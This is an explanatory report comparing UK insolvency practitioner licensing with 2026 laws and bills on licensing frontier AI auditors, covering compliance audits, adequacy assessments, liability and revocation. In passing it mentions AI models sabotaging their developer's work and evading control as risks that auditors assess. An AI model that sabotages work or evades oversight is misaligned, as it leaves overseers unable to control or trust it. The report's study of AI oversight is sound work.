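# Licensing frontier AI auditors through recognised professional bodies, on the model of UK insolvency practitioners

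## What insolvency licensing and frontier AI auditing are

In the United Kingdom, an insolvency practitioner is a person licensed to take charge of the affairs of a company or individual that cannot pay its debts. Only the Official Receiver, a government officer, may do the job without a licence. Licences come from four professional bodies, which the government recognises and oversees. A frontier AI auditor is an outsider who examines the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models and reports on whether their safety claims and precautions hold up. Nobody needs a licence to do that in Britain. Insolvency work was also open to anyone until Parliament required a licence, and some people now want the same requirement for AI auditing.

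### The practitioner's job

Suppose a furniture maker in Leeds owes money to its bank, its timber suppliers, the tax authority and forty customers who have paid deposits. R3, the trade association for insolvency practitioners, explains that a company is insolvent if it can't pay its bills as they fall due or if it owes more than it owns. If the furniture maker is insolvent, its directors can start a creditors' voluntary liquidation. The company stops trading at once and a licensed practitioner becomes its liquidator, according to The Gazette's *Quick guide to liquidation*.

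From then on the liquidator controls the business. According to the official guide *Liquidate your limited company*, the liquidator settles legal disputes and outstanding contracts, sells the assets, pays the liquidation costs and the final VAT bill, and pays the creditors. For the furniture maker, that means finding a buyer for the saws and the van, deciding what to do about a half-built kitchen, and working out how much each creditor gets. The liquidator also interviews the directors, reports on what went wrong and has the company removed from the register.

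The liquidator must also investigate the directors' conduct and report on it to the Insolvency Service, the government agency that oversees the system, according to The Gazette's *What is the role of a liquidator?*. R3's *What is an insolvency practitioner?* says practitioners have powers to trace missing assets and reverse transactions made before the insolvency. For example, if the managing director sold a lathe to a brother-in-law for a tenth of its value a month before the company failed, the liquidator can try to recover it.

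Creditors see very little of the liquidator's work. A timber supplier owed £8,000 can read the liquidator's reports at Companies House, the public register of companies, but cannot watch the buyers bid, and checking the sale could easily cost the full £8,000. A bad liquidator could sell cheaply to a friend, go easy on the directors or run up costs that leave less for everyone else. Because the directors start a voluntary liquidation, they may also have introduced the liquidator who has to investigate their conduct. The law deals with this partly by imposing a duty. R3 explains that, except in extremely rare cases, the practitioner is responsible to the creditors as a whole, and not to the company or any one creditor. But this duty gives little protection to creditors who can't tell whether the practitioner is keeping it, so they need some assurance about the practitioner before the work begins.

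### Why Parliament introduced licensing

Until the 1980s, the UK had few restrictions on who could work as an insolvency practitioner. In January 1985, Lord Cameron of Lochbroom told the House of Lords that "at present, with few exceptions, anyone can act as an insolvency practitioner" (Hansard's *Insolvency Bill [HL]*). A committee under Sir Kenneth Cork had already recommended professional standards and compulsory insurance against dishonesty for every practitioner in 1982, after a five-year review of insolvency law. In February 1983, the MP Alfred Morris asked the government to curb the "undesirable individuals" who were working as liquidators without suitable qualifications (Hansard, 1983).

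In the April debate in Hansard (1985), Alex Fletcher, the minister who took the Bill through the Commons, blamed the absence of checks for "a small but unacceptable number of abuses". Neither Fletcher nor Lord Cameron put a figure on the abuses, and both accepted that most practitioners gave no cause for complaint. The case for licensing was that a minority was harming creditors and the public had to be able to trust whoever handled an insolvency.

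The government first planned for the Secretary of State to issue certificates, with a power to delegate the task. By July it had given professional bodies the central role. A new clause, set out in Hansard (1985), authorised any member of a "recognised professional body" to act if the body's rules allowed it. The first section of the *Insolvency Act 1985* barred unqualified people from acting as practitioners, and Parliament re-enacted the scheme in the Insolvency Act 1986, which still governs it. The purpose was to clean up the profession, and Verrill later judged, in *Unlicensed debt advisers and conflicting regulatory bodies*, that to a certain extent it worked. Verrill also reported that officials and the regulators themselves were still nervous about whether licensing and monitoring had been effective. There were then eight regulators for at most 2,000 practitioners.

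Today the Secretary of State recognises the professional bodies that license insolvency practitioners, and the Insolvency Service oversees those bodies day to day. For this reason the Insolvency Service is often called the "regulator of regulators", according to the government guide *How insolvency practitioners are authorised in Great Britain*. The four recognised bodies are the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), its Scottish and Irish counterparts, and the Insolvency Practitioners Association. They issue the licences, inspect the holders' work and discipline them. Only individuals can hold a licence, not firms, according to ICAEW's *Qualifying as an insolvency practitioner*. R3 counted 1,565 practitioners at the start of 2019. The Insolvency Practitioners Association's *IPA Response* (2025) gives its own share as over 600.

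### What a frontier AI auditor does

Users, insurers and governments are in something like the timber supplier's position when they deal with an AI developer. They bear part of the damage if a model helps a criminal or leaks private data, but they can't see how carefully the developer tested it. Publishing more would only partly solve this. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They want outside auditors to have deep, secure access to non-public information, verify developers' claims, and judge systems and practices against relevant standards. They define "frontier" AI as general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the state of the art, whereas legislators often use a threshold of computing power.

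Insolvency practitioners and AI auditors have few tasks in common, but in both occupations outsiders depend on work they cannot watch. A liquidator takes over the company and acts for it, whereas an auditor examines and reports while the developer stays in charge. The developer may well be the auditor's client. In *Going pro?*, a study based on interviews with 15 professionals and experts, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) call an assessor under contract to the client "second-party" and reserve "third-party" for one without such a contract, though they acknowledge that the distinction is not always clear in practice.

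People use "AI audit" for at least three kinds of work. A **compliance audit** checks whether a developer followed the law or its own frontier AI framework, which is its published set of rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. For example, a framework might promise that before every release, the developer will test whether the model can help with biological weapons and a named executive will sign the result. The auditor would check the records for the last release to see whether the test took place and the executive signed before launch. Such questions have fairly clear answers, but the answers can be shallow. One AI auditor complained to Groves and colleagues that a company could meet some criteria of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount".

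In an **adequacy assessment**, the auditor judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. For example, the auditor might read a developer's argument that its model is unlikely to sabotage the company's work, examine the evidence and say whether the conclusion follows. METR, a non-profit research group, reviewed a report making this kind of argument by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance, which they also describe as the peak of current practice. Standards for such work are still at an early stage, so much depends on the assessor's own judgement.

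A **model evaluation** is a test of the model itself. An evaluator might set it loose on a practice computer network and record how far it gets in breaking in. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that they found safety problems which the developers then dealt with. (Those authors use "evaluation" more broadly, for studies of organisations as well as models.)

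A developer can do well on one of these and badly on another. It might follow every line of a framework that sets the bar too low, or its model might behave impeccably in tests but be stored on servers that a competent thief could break into. Brundage and colleagues call mistaking a part for the whole an "abstraction error". The differences also matter for licensing, because the three jobs call for different people. Research with the Alan Turing Institute, summarised in the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), found that governance audits rely on leadership and strategy, while technical assessments need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. A licence to "audit AI" would have to specify which of the three jobs it covered.

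The organisations now assessing frontier AI include METR, the two government institutes and private security firms such as Irregular, which evaluated the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed each other's systems. AI assurance, which covers any service that measures and reports an AI system's trustworthiness, is a much larger trade. The UK government counts over 524 companies in the British market, though independent third-party firms are a relatively small part of it.

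As of December 2025, frontier AI auditing as Brundage and colleagues define it did not yet exist. They found that most evaluators could do no more with a model than an ordinary user could. Participation was voluntary, and evaluators depended on frontier developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

### The proposal, and what "licence" means in it

The proposal would apply the same three layers to frontier AI auditing. Parliament would make some or all of this auditing reserved work, meaning work that is illegal to do without a licence. Recognised professional bodies would license individual auditors and inspect their work. A public authority with statutory powers would oversee those bodies. Anyone who signed a frontier AI audit without a licence would be breaking the law, as an unlicensed liquidator does now.

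Brundage and colleagues propose a different structure, with a single non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and an accreditation programme for auditors. The government would give final approval to the non-profit's standards. The UK government has chosen a milder approach, in which a consortium will write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and may later work towards a certification or registration scheme. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, leads the consortium's work on professionalisation, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*.

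Licensing, certification, accreditation and registration turn up in all these plans, and they are easy to confuse.

**Licensing** is the strictest: without the licence, a person may not lawfully do the work.

**Certification** is a statement by an organisation that a person, product or process meets set criteria. Groves and colleagues note that BABL AI and ForHumanity already train and certify AI auditors under their own programmes. People without these certificates can still audit.

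Standards bodies use **accreditation** to mean an official body's confirmation that an organisation is competent to test, inspect or certify others. In Britain, that official body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). UKAS is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. In 2025, the UK government found that none of the existing certificates for AI assurance skills came from a UKAS-accredited organisation.

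**Registration** is entry on an official list, and the conditions of entry vary widely. The UK government has a demanding version in mind, in which a regulated industry authority assesses a person's existing skills, knowledge and experience against a professional standard.

Specialists do not use these terms consistently. In labour economics, *A Review of Occupational Regulation and its Impact* (Forth, Bryson and colleagues, 2011) treats licensing, certification and registration as legal forms of regulation, and reserves "accreditation" for voluntary schemes with no state involvement. The accreditation programme that Brundage and colleagues propose would issue "tiered certifications", and their auditor of auditors could revoke an accreditation. Whether that accreditation amounts to a licence or a voluntary credential depends on the law around it. The name is a less reliable guide than what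 happens to a person who does the work without the credential.

An auditor who loses a licence for bad work can no longer practise, whereas one who loses a certificate loses only the clients who care about it. Groves and colleagues also warn that a voluntary certificate could end up marking its holder as a novice. One of their interviewees said that plenty of people "in the trenches" already have the expertise and don't need another certificate. A compulsory licence avoids this problem because experienced auditors need it too, but it shuts out capable people who haven't qualified, and frontier auditing does not have many capable people to spare.

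The UK government thinks that setting up a regulated industry body and a professional standard straight away may be premature, because nobody has yet settled which skills the profession needs. Hansard shows that when Fletcher moved the Insolvency Bill in the Commons in 1985, ministers were proposing to license insolvency practitioners before any final decision on the training and experience required. But Fletcher could turn to accountancy and legal bodies that had long regulated their members, and he expected any body seeking approval to have a qualifying examination and effective disciplinary procedures. AI auditing has no obvious equivalent to these bodies. When Groves and colleagues asked interviewees who should certify AI auditors, many suggested their own organisation.

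## Who may audit a frontier AI developer under the laws and bills of 2026

American legislators began writing rules for frontier AI auditors when the occupation had no qualification and few practitioners. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal legislation, executive actions and industry proposals. Illinois now requires large developers to hire an outside auditor. From 2029, California will forbid unregistered auditors to sell their services. A bill in Congress would license the organisations that assess the largest companies.

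British insolvency law requires a practitioner for a liquidation and controls who may act as one, but each AI regime does only part of this. The regimes can be compared by which developers need an audit, who may carry it out, who approves the auditor, and what happens to an auditor who does the job badly.

### Illinois requires the audit but not a licence

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The state House had passed it by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to the legislation tracker LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

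The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies its main duties to "large frontier developers". Each must publish a frontier AI framework and update it every year. The framework must cover catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, internal governance and the dangers of models the company uses only in-house. From 2028, each large developer must also hire an independent third party for an annual audit.

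In Illinois, the auditor must have "demonstrated competence", and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The state sets no examination, keeps no register and has no public body that approves auditors, so in practice the developer decides whether a candidate is competent. It could hire METR, a large accounting firm or a new consultancy run by two former AI engineers.

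If the consultancy's work proved worthless, Illinois would have no licence to revoke. The Act sets civil penalties for violations but gives private citizens no right to sue. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security runs the reporting system and issues guidance, in consultation with the Attorney General, and that guidance might in time cover auditors in more detail. The rules on publishing audit results may also help, since outsiders will be able to spot a thin report once the first audits appear.

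### The FRONTIER Act has two kinds of auditor

The most detailed scheme is still a bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. It has six sponsors, three from each party (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. OpenAI, which would almost certainly fall into the bill's top tier, supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

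Despite its support, the bill has not yet had a vote, and in early September it was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills to leave committee had reached the House floor. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

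#### Which developers fall into which tier

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. It sorts developers of such models into tiers by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous three years.

A **large frontier developer** has both earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A **very large frontier developer** has both earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A start-up that has earned $200 million and spent $3 billion on AI is large. A company that has earned $30 billion but spent $9 billion on AI is also large, not very large, because its spending is below $10 billion.

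The Secretary of Commerce would appoint an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to run the scheme. The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover its developer.

#### The compliance auditor needs no licence

Every large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, follow it, and hire a third party each year to check that it has done so. The conditions for this compliance audit resemble those in Illinois. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the findings.

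The auditor gets access to the records, staff and systems that the work reasonably requires. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and may restrict copying and even note-taking. These limits are reasonable because a stolen file could reveal trade secrets or help an attacker. But an auditor with few notes has little evidence to show anyone who later checks the audit.

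The audit report must explain whether the developer "substantially complied" with its framework, describe any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also name the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. A lead auditor signs it, and the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

No public authority approves this auditor. A developer that breaks the rules risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each further day counts as a new violation. The bill contains no matching penalty for the auditor. If an auditor carelessly missed that a developer had skipped half its promised tests, the client might sue for breach of contract, but the bill would not stop the auditor from taking new clients.

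#### The licensed organisation judges whether safeguards are good enough

Very large developers need this annual compliance audit too, because the bill's duties are cumulative. They must also retain an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Under Secretary. In its adequacy assessment, the IVO examines the company's framework, its governance, and how it monitors and responds to risks, and judges whether these achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

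The bill defines that phrase as mitigation good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

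This question is very hard for an assessor to answer. Suppose a model speeds up drug research but also slightly helps someone make a pathogen. The IVO would have to estimate both effects and compare them, and two competent assessors could easily disagree. By contrast, a compliance auditor checking whether a test took place can look up the date.

To get a licence, an applicant submits a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan must set out:

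- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods the applicant will use;
- how it will prescribe corrective action and check that the developer takes it;
- how its methods will keep up with changes in AI;
- which subcontractors it will use;
- the technical qualifications of its own staff and of the subcontractors.

The Under Secretary must then find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks may advise whether to grant or revoke a licence.

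A British insolvency practitioner qualifies as an individual, whereas the FRONTIER Act approves an organisation together with its method. The bill lets any "person or entity" apply, so a single expert could in theory do so, but it requires no examination and gives no separate licence to the partner who signs the reports. If an IVO lost its licence for bad work, the partner responsible could join another IVO, unless the regulations on staff prevented it.

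The approach has some advantages for a young field. There is no standard examination in frontier AI auditing, but an expert panel can review a plan without one. A large assessment also needs people with different skills, perhaps a biologist, a security engineer and someone who understands corporate governance. The bill allows an IVO to subcontract part of the work to specialists, but the IVO stays responsible for all of it.

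#### What an IVO must report, and how it can lose its licence

An IVO must report at least once every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for a softer version before the government sees it. The lead assessment partner certifies that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts, and that the work followed the regulations.

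The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will respond to the recommendations, and the IVO has another seven days to give its opinion on whether that response is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer must send the opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted version of the report.

If the IVO concludes that new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, for example because a model is much better at hacking than the tests suggested, it must file a supplementary report within seven days rather than wait six months. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then order the developer to suspend work on the model or stop using it.

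The Under Secretary can check the IVO's work as well as the developer's. The IVO must keep its unredacted reports and supporting material for at least five years and hand them over on request. The Under Secretary can also order a new assessment to reproduce or validate the findings of an earlier one. These powers are the closest equivalent to the monitoring visits that recognised bodies make to insolvency practitioners, although the bill sets no regular cycle of inspection.

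Regulations under the bill must require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence in six situations. Four concern the IVO's own conduct: its plan is materially misleading, it departs from the plan so far that it can't do its job properly, it loses its independence from the industry, or it fails in its other duties under the bill. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if technology makes the IVO's methods obsolete, even if the IVO has done nothing wrong.

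Under the remaining ground, which is the harshest, the Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models that the IVO verified fail to achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure came from the developer's refusal to act. For example, an IVO that told a developer in March to fix its protections against biological misuse would keep its licence if the developer ignored the advice and the protections failed in June. An IVO that missed the problem would lose its licence, even if any competent assessor would have missed it too.

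This gives IVOs a strong reason to report every weakness they find. It may also tempt them to pad their reports with recommendations, so that they can point to a warning whatever goes wrong. There may be so few IVOs that the Under Secretary hesitates to remove one. To address a possible shortage, the bill would start its assessment duty only a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with room for a client, and would require an annual report to Congress on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs.

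#### Payment, liability and state law

The developer hires its own IVO, an arrangement with well-known objections. The bill explicitly bans results-based pay only for compliance auditors. For IVOs, it leaves the details of funding and conflicts of interest to regulations, which must require IVOs to report their funding sources and to audit the independence of their own staff and leaders.

Nobody can sue an IVO over losses from a catastrophic risk if it held a licence when it made the assessment, except for death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct. The claimant must prove this by clear and convincing evidence in a federal court. An IVO that followed the Act and the Under Secretary's rules cannot count as having committed wilful misconduct.

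If a model helped attackers shut down a port, causing $2 billion of damage but no injuries, the port's owner could not recover anything from the IVO, however careless its assessment had been. The unlicensed compliance auditor has no such immunity. The IVO's immunity may attract applicants to a risky new line of work, since few firms could survive a billion-dollar claim. But it also removes one of the usual reasons for a professional to be careful, which leaves the licence as the main safeguard against careless assessments.

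The U.S. House of Representatives bill forbids an IVO to knowingly make a material misrepresentation, but its civil penalties apply to the developer. The main sanction for a dishonest IVO is therefore the loss of its licence, as it is for an obsolete one.

The Act would also bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose new substantive obligations on AI developers in the field of third-party audits of catastrophic risk. That would probably displace the Illinois audit duty. A state law that regulates auditors would have a better chance of surviving, because the ban concerns obligations on developers.

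### California, Virginia and Connecticut start with the auditor

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two bills about AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that gave evidence for both bills, describes them in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* as a framework within which independent verification organisations (IVOs) can begin to operate. According to the article, only Illinois requires audits.

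AB 1405 requires California's Government Operations Agency to set up a public AI Auditor Registry by 1 January 2029, according to the bill digest published by CalMatters, a non-profit news organisation. From that date, an unregistered person may not offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". The agency will charge an annual fee and give each auditor a unique registration number, and the public will be able to report a registered auditor's misconduct.

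California's registration requirement works like a licence, because anyone who sells a covered audit without registering breaks the law. Of the measures enacted in 2026, it comes closest to making AI auditing reserved work. It applies to individuals as well as companies, but the entry test looks much lighter than the one for insolvency practitioners. StateScoop reports that AB 1405 sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, and the digest mentions no examination or period of supervised work. Such a register can identify auditors and help the state find dishonest ones, but it offers less protection against auditors who don't understand the models.

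SB 813 is meant to deal with expertise. The law is short (1,669 words in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) and leaves most of the substance for later. The Government Operations Agency will convene working groups to develop standards and procedures for IVOs. An analysis for a California Assembly committee, written before the bill passed, described an IVO as an AI auditor that the agency has designated as having demonstrated expertise. California may therefore end up with two levels, a compulsory register for all auditors and a credential for specialists that is harder to get.

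The same analysis defined a covered audit as either a check on whether an AI system complies with state law or an assessment under an "advanced safety standard". Definitions like these determine which work requires a licence. If a developer hired an outsider to test a model's hacking skills for the developer's own information, the test might not be a covered audit, and an unregistered tester could still do it.

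California may soon add a requirement that major AI companies have auditors. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reported in December on the proposed Assure Act, which would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models. If it passes, California would, like UK insolvency law, make the work compulsory and restrict it to a closed list of people.

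Virginia's HB 797 told the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study how an existing or new state agency could license independent verification organisations, and to recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

Section 33 of Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 would set up a voluntary pilot with no more than five IVOs, according to OLR's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), an analysis by the state legislature's research office of the bill as it stood in April. The Department of Consumer Protection would run the pilot from July 2027 until the end of June 2030. The pilot would cover AI models in general and harms such as personal injury, property damage and breaches of privacy, so both frontier developers and companies with modest customer-service models could take part.

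An applicant has considerable freedom to choose its own test. It names the risks it wants to assess, proposes a definition of an acceptable level for each, and supplies measurable targets and a method for checking them. It must also describe its staff's qualifications and its safeguards against conflicts of interest. If the commissioner of consumer protection approves the application, the two sign a memorandum setting the programme's scope and minimum auditing standards. The IVO reports every year to the state's attorney general.

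Joining is voluntary, so the bill gives developers an incentive. If someone sues a developer over an injury or property damage from a verified model, the developer can present the verification as evidence, provided the harm falls within the scope the state approved. The evidence is inadmissible if the developer acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a required correction. It also carries no weight in enforcement by the attorney general or a state agency.

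The commissioner may suspend or remove an IVO if its process is ineffective or misleading, if it breaks its memorandum, or if it turns out not to be independent. As under the federal bill, the commissioner may also remove an IVO after a model it verified causes harm, but here the harm must reflect a material deficiency in the IVO's own methods or standards. This condition makes the rule fairer to assessors than the federal one, under which a competent IVO could lose its licence through bad luck. The commissioner can also end an approval in the public interest.

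An IVO that loses its place in Connecticut's pilot could still assess AI models. It would lose only the state's approval and the legal benefit that approval brings to clients, so the approval is more like a certificate than a licence. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028 and consider reciprocity with other states. Without reciprocity, auditors might need to satisfy a different authority in every state where they work.

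### New York, the European Union and the UK do not license auditors

An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have required large developers to have a third party audit their compliance every year. Legislators dropped that duty before they passed the bill in 2025. The law instead relies on developers' published safety protocols and incident reports, so it does not need to define who qualifies as an auditor.

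The EU's AI Act requires testing but lets the developer do it itself. Under Article 55, the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, so the European rules can apply to models trained with less computation.

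The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further. Developers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to bring in adequately qualified, independent external evaluators as well as testing their models themselves. A signatory can skip external evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it made an early effort to find a qualified evaluator and failed. The second exception allows for a possible shortage of evaluators, but a developer that searches half-heartedly could also benefit from it.

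The developer chooses the evaluator, and no European authority licenses people or organisations for the role. If the evaluator does poor work, the developer still bears the legal risk and has to satisfy the Commission that its own evaluation was adequate. The evaluator also has a narrower task than an IVO, because it tests models, while developers send their frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI.

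Under Article 92, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. In both cases the Commission chooses who examines the model, so the developer cannot pick a more lenient examiner.

When the UK government published its assurance roadmap in 2025, no statute required a frontier developer to hire an outside auditor for its models. British law provides for other kinds of compulsory audit, but these would not show the public whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The Companies Act 2006 requires large companies to have a registered auditor check their accounts, and the Data Protection Act 2018 allows the data protection regulator to inspect how an organisation handles personal information.

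Insolvency practitioners have work because the law requires someone to do it. If Parliament licensed AI auditors without requiring audits, developers could choose not to commission any. Licensing might even reduce outside scrutiny by making these voluntary audits more expensive. For licensing to work as it does in insolvency, Britain would also need to require audits, as the upper tier of the FRONTIER Act does.

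In each scheme that approves auditors, a government department or agency itself decides which ones to approve, whereas British insolvency law gives that job to professional bodies.

| Regime | Must developers have an audit? | Does the auditor need a licence? | Organisation or individual? | What can happen to a bad auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK insolvency law, for comparison | Liquidations need a practitioner | Yes, from a recognised professional body | Individual | Discipline, including loss of licence |
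| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Yes, large developers, yearly from 2028 | No | Neither | No licence to lose |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | Yes, large and very large developers, yearly | No | Neither | No penalty in the bill |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment (bill) | Yes, very large developers, with reports at least every six months | Yes, from the Under Secretary of Commerce | Organisation, though any "person or entity" may apply | Loss of licence |
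| California AB 1405 (law) | No | Yes in effect, through compulsory registration from 2029 | Either | The public can report misconduct to the state agency |
| California SB 813 (law) | No | Standards for IVOs still to come | Organisation | Procedures still to come |
| Virginia HB 797 (law) | No | Not yet, but the state is studying a licence | Organisation | Not yet settled |
| Connecticut SB 5, section 33 (as of April 2026) | No | No, but up to five IVOs can win state approval | Organisation | Suspension or loss of approval |
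| New York RAISE Act (law) | No | No | Neither | No rule |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Outside model evaluation for signatories of the code, with exceptions | No | Neither | The legal risk stays with the developer |
| UK law on frontier AI (as of 2025) | No | No | Neither | No rule |

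## How the UK government recognises and oversees the bodies that license insolvency practitioners

Part XIII of the Insolvency Act 1986, much of which Parliament rewrote in 2015, divides power over insolvency licensing between the Secretary of State for Business and Trade and the recognised professional bodies. Three bodies now issue licences: ICAEW, the Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland (ICAS) and the Insolvency Practitioners Association (IPA). A fourth, Chartered Accountants Ireland, gave up the role in June 2025.

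### The offence of acting without a licence

The law defines the reserved work by listing roles. Anyone who acts as a liquidator, an administrator, a trustee in bankruptcy or the supervisor of a voluntary debt arrangement is acting as an insolvency practitioner, according to the Insolvency Service's manual *Qualification and Authorisation* (2012). Anyone who does so without being qualified risks a fine, imprisonment or both. A liquidator needs a licence even if the company is solvent, for example when winding up a healthy family firm because its owners are retiring. A receiver appointed by a bank under a fixed charge, for example to sell one mortgaged building, does not need one.

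A list of roles makes the offence fairly easy to apply, because there is rarely any doubt about who a company's liquidator is. An offence for AI auditors would need an equally clear trigger, such as signing an audit report that a statute requires.

Since October 2015, practitioners have also been able to hold a partial licence, which covers only companies or only individuals. Under the *Deregulation Act 2015*, a companies-only practitioner commits the same offence by knowingly taking on a company that still has debts from its membership of a partnership. A practitioner who discovers such debts after taking on the company has seven business days to ask a court either to let them continue or to appoint a replacement.

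Few practitioners have wanted a partial licence. In 2021, about 97% of those who took appointments were licensed to handle both company and personal insolvencies. Partial licences could still suit AI auditing better, since a person may be able to check a developer's records but not to judge its safeguards against biological weapons.

### How a body wins recognition

Section 391 of the *Insolvency Act 1986* allows the Secretary of State to recognise a body by order if it regulates the practice of a profession or is about to do so. The body must also have rules, and intend to enforce them, to ensure that its practitioners are "fit and proper persons" with acceptable education, practical training and experience. Its rules and practices must serve a set of regulatory objectives.

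The words about a body that is "going to" regulate a profession come from the *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015*. They appear to let a new organisation apply before it has licensed anyone, which would matter in an occupation with no long-established body. An applicant must submit its rules, policies and any written guidance for practitioners. The Secretary of State can refuse a suitable applicant if the existing bodies make another one unnecessary, but must give written reasons.

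The Act treats anyone subject to a body's rules as a member, even if they haven't joined it, so ICAEW can license someone who isn't a chartered accountant.

Parliament added the regulatory objectives in 2015. Section 391C of the *Insolvency Act 1986* lists four:

- a system of regulation that treats people fairly and produces consistent outcomes;
- an independent and competitive profession that provides high-quality services at a fair and reasonable cost, acts with integrity and considers the interests of all creditors;
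- the largest possible returns to creditors, paid promptly;
- the public interest.

A body must act in line with these objectives as far as is reasonably practicable, while the Secretary of State need only "have regard" to them.

The objectives can conflict within a single case. The liquidator of the furniture maker in Leeds might be able to pay creditors 20p in the pound this year, or sue the managing director and perhaps pay 30p in three years. The third objective covers both the size of returns and their promptness, and the Act does not rank them. If a creditor complained, the body would have to decide whether the liquidator's choice was reasonable.

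Two bodies could answer that question differently. The Insolvency Service's guidance on the new law, *Insolvency practitioner regulation* (2015), encouraged consistency but did not require the bodies to take an identical approach. The agency expected each body to compare its results with those the others published. The guidance allowed for the differences that the government complained about six years later.

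### What the government can do about a bad regulator

Before October 2015, a minister who was unhappy with a recognised body had little formal power except to withdraw its recognition. That threat was hard to use against a large body such as ICAEW, because about half of all practitioners would have needed a new licence. The 2015 legislation added sanctions that the Insolvency Service (2017) called "more proportionate", and the agency applies them on the Secretary of State's behalf.

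The Insolvency Service can issue a **direction** to a body if it is satisfied that the body's conduct is harming one of the regulatory objectives, or is likely to. For example, if a body has left dozens of complaints unresolved for three years, the direction might require it to clear the backlog, change its complaints procedure or start proceedings against a particular practitioner. The Insolvency Service must first send the body a draft with its reasons and allow at least 28 days for a reply. It must publish the final direction, unless the direction concerns proceedings against an individual.

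The Insolvency Service can **fine** a body that disobeys or breaks other requirements of insolvency law. The Act sets no maximum fine, but the body can appeal to the High Court, or to the Court of Session in Scotland, on the ground that the amount is unreasonable. The money goes to the Treasury, so the Insolvency Service gains nothing by imposing a large fine.

A **reprimand** is a published statement criticising the body. The test for issuing one is the same as for a direction, and the Insolvency Service can issue it alone or with another sanction.

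The last resort is **revocation**, which either ends the body's recognition or limits it to issuing partial licences. The Insolvency Service must publish its proposal and allow time for comments from the body, its practitioners and anyone else likely to be affected. The revocation order can let the practitioners keep working for a set period, so that a liquidator halfway through selling a factory doesn't have to stop immediately.

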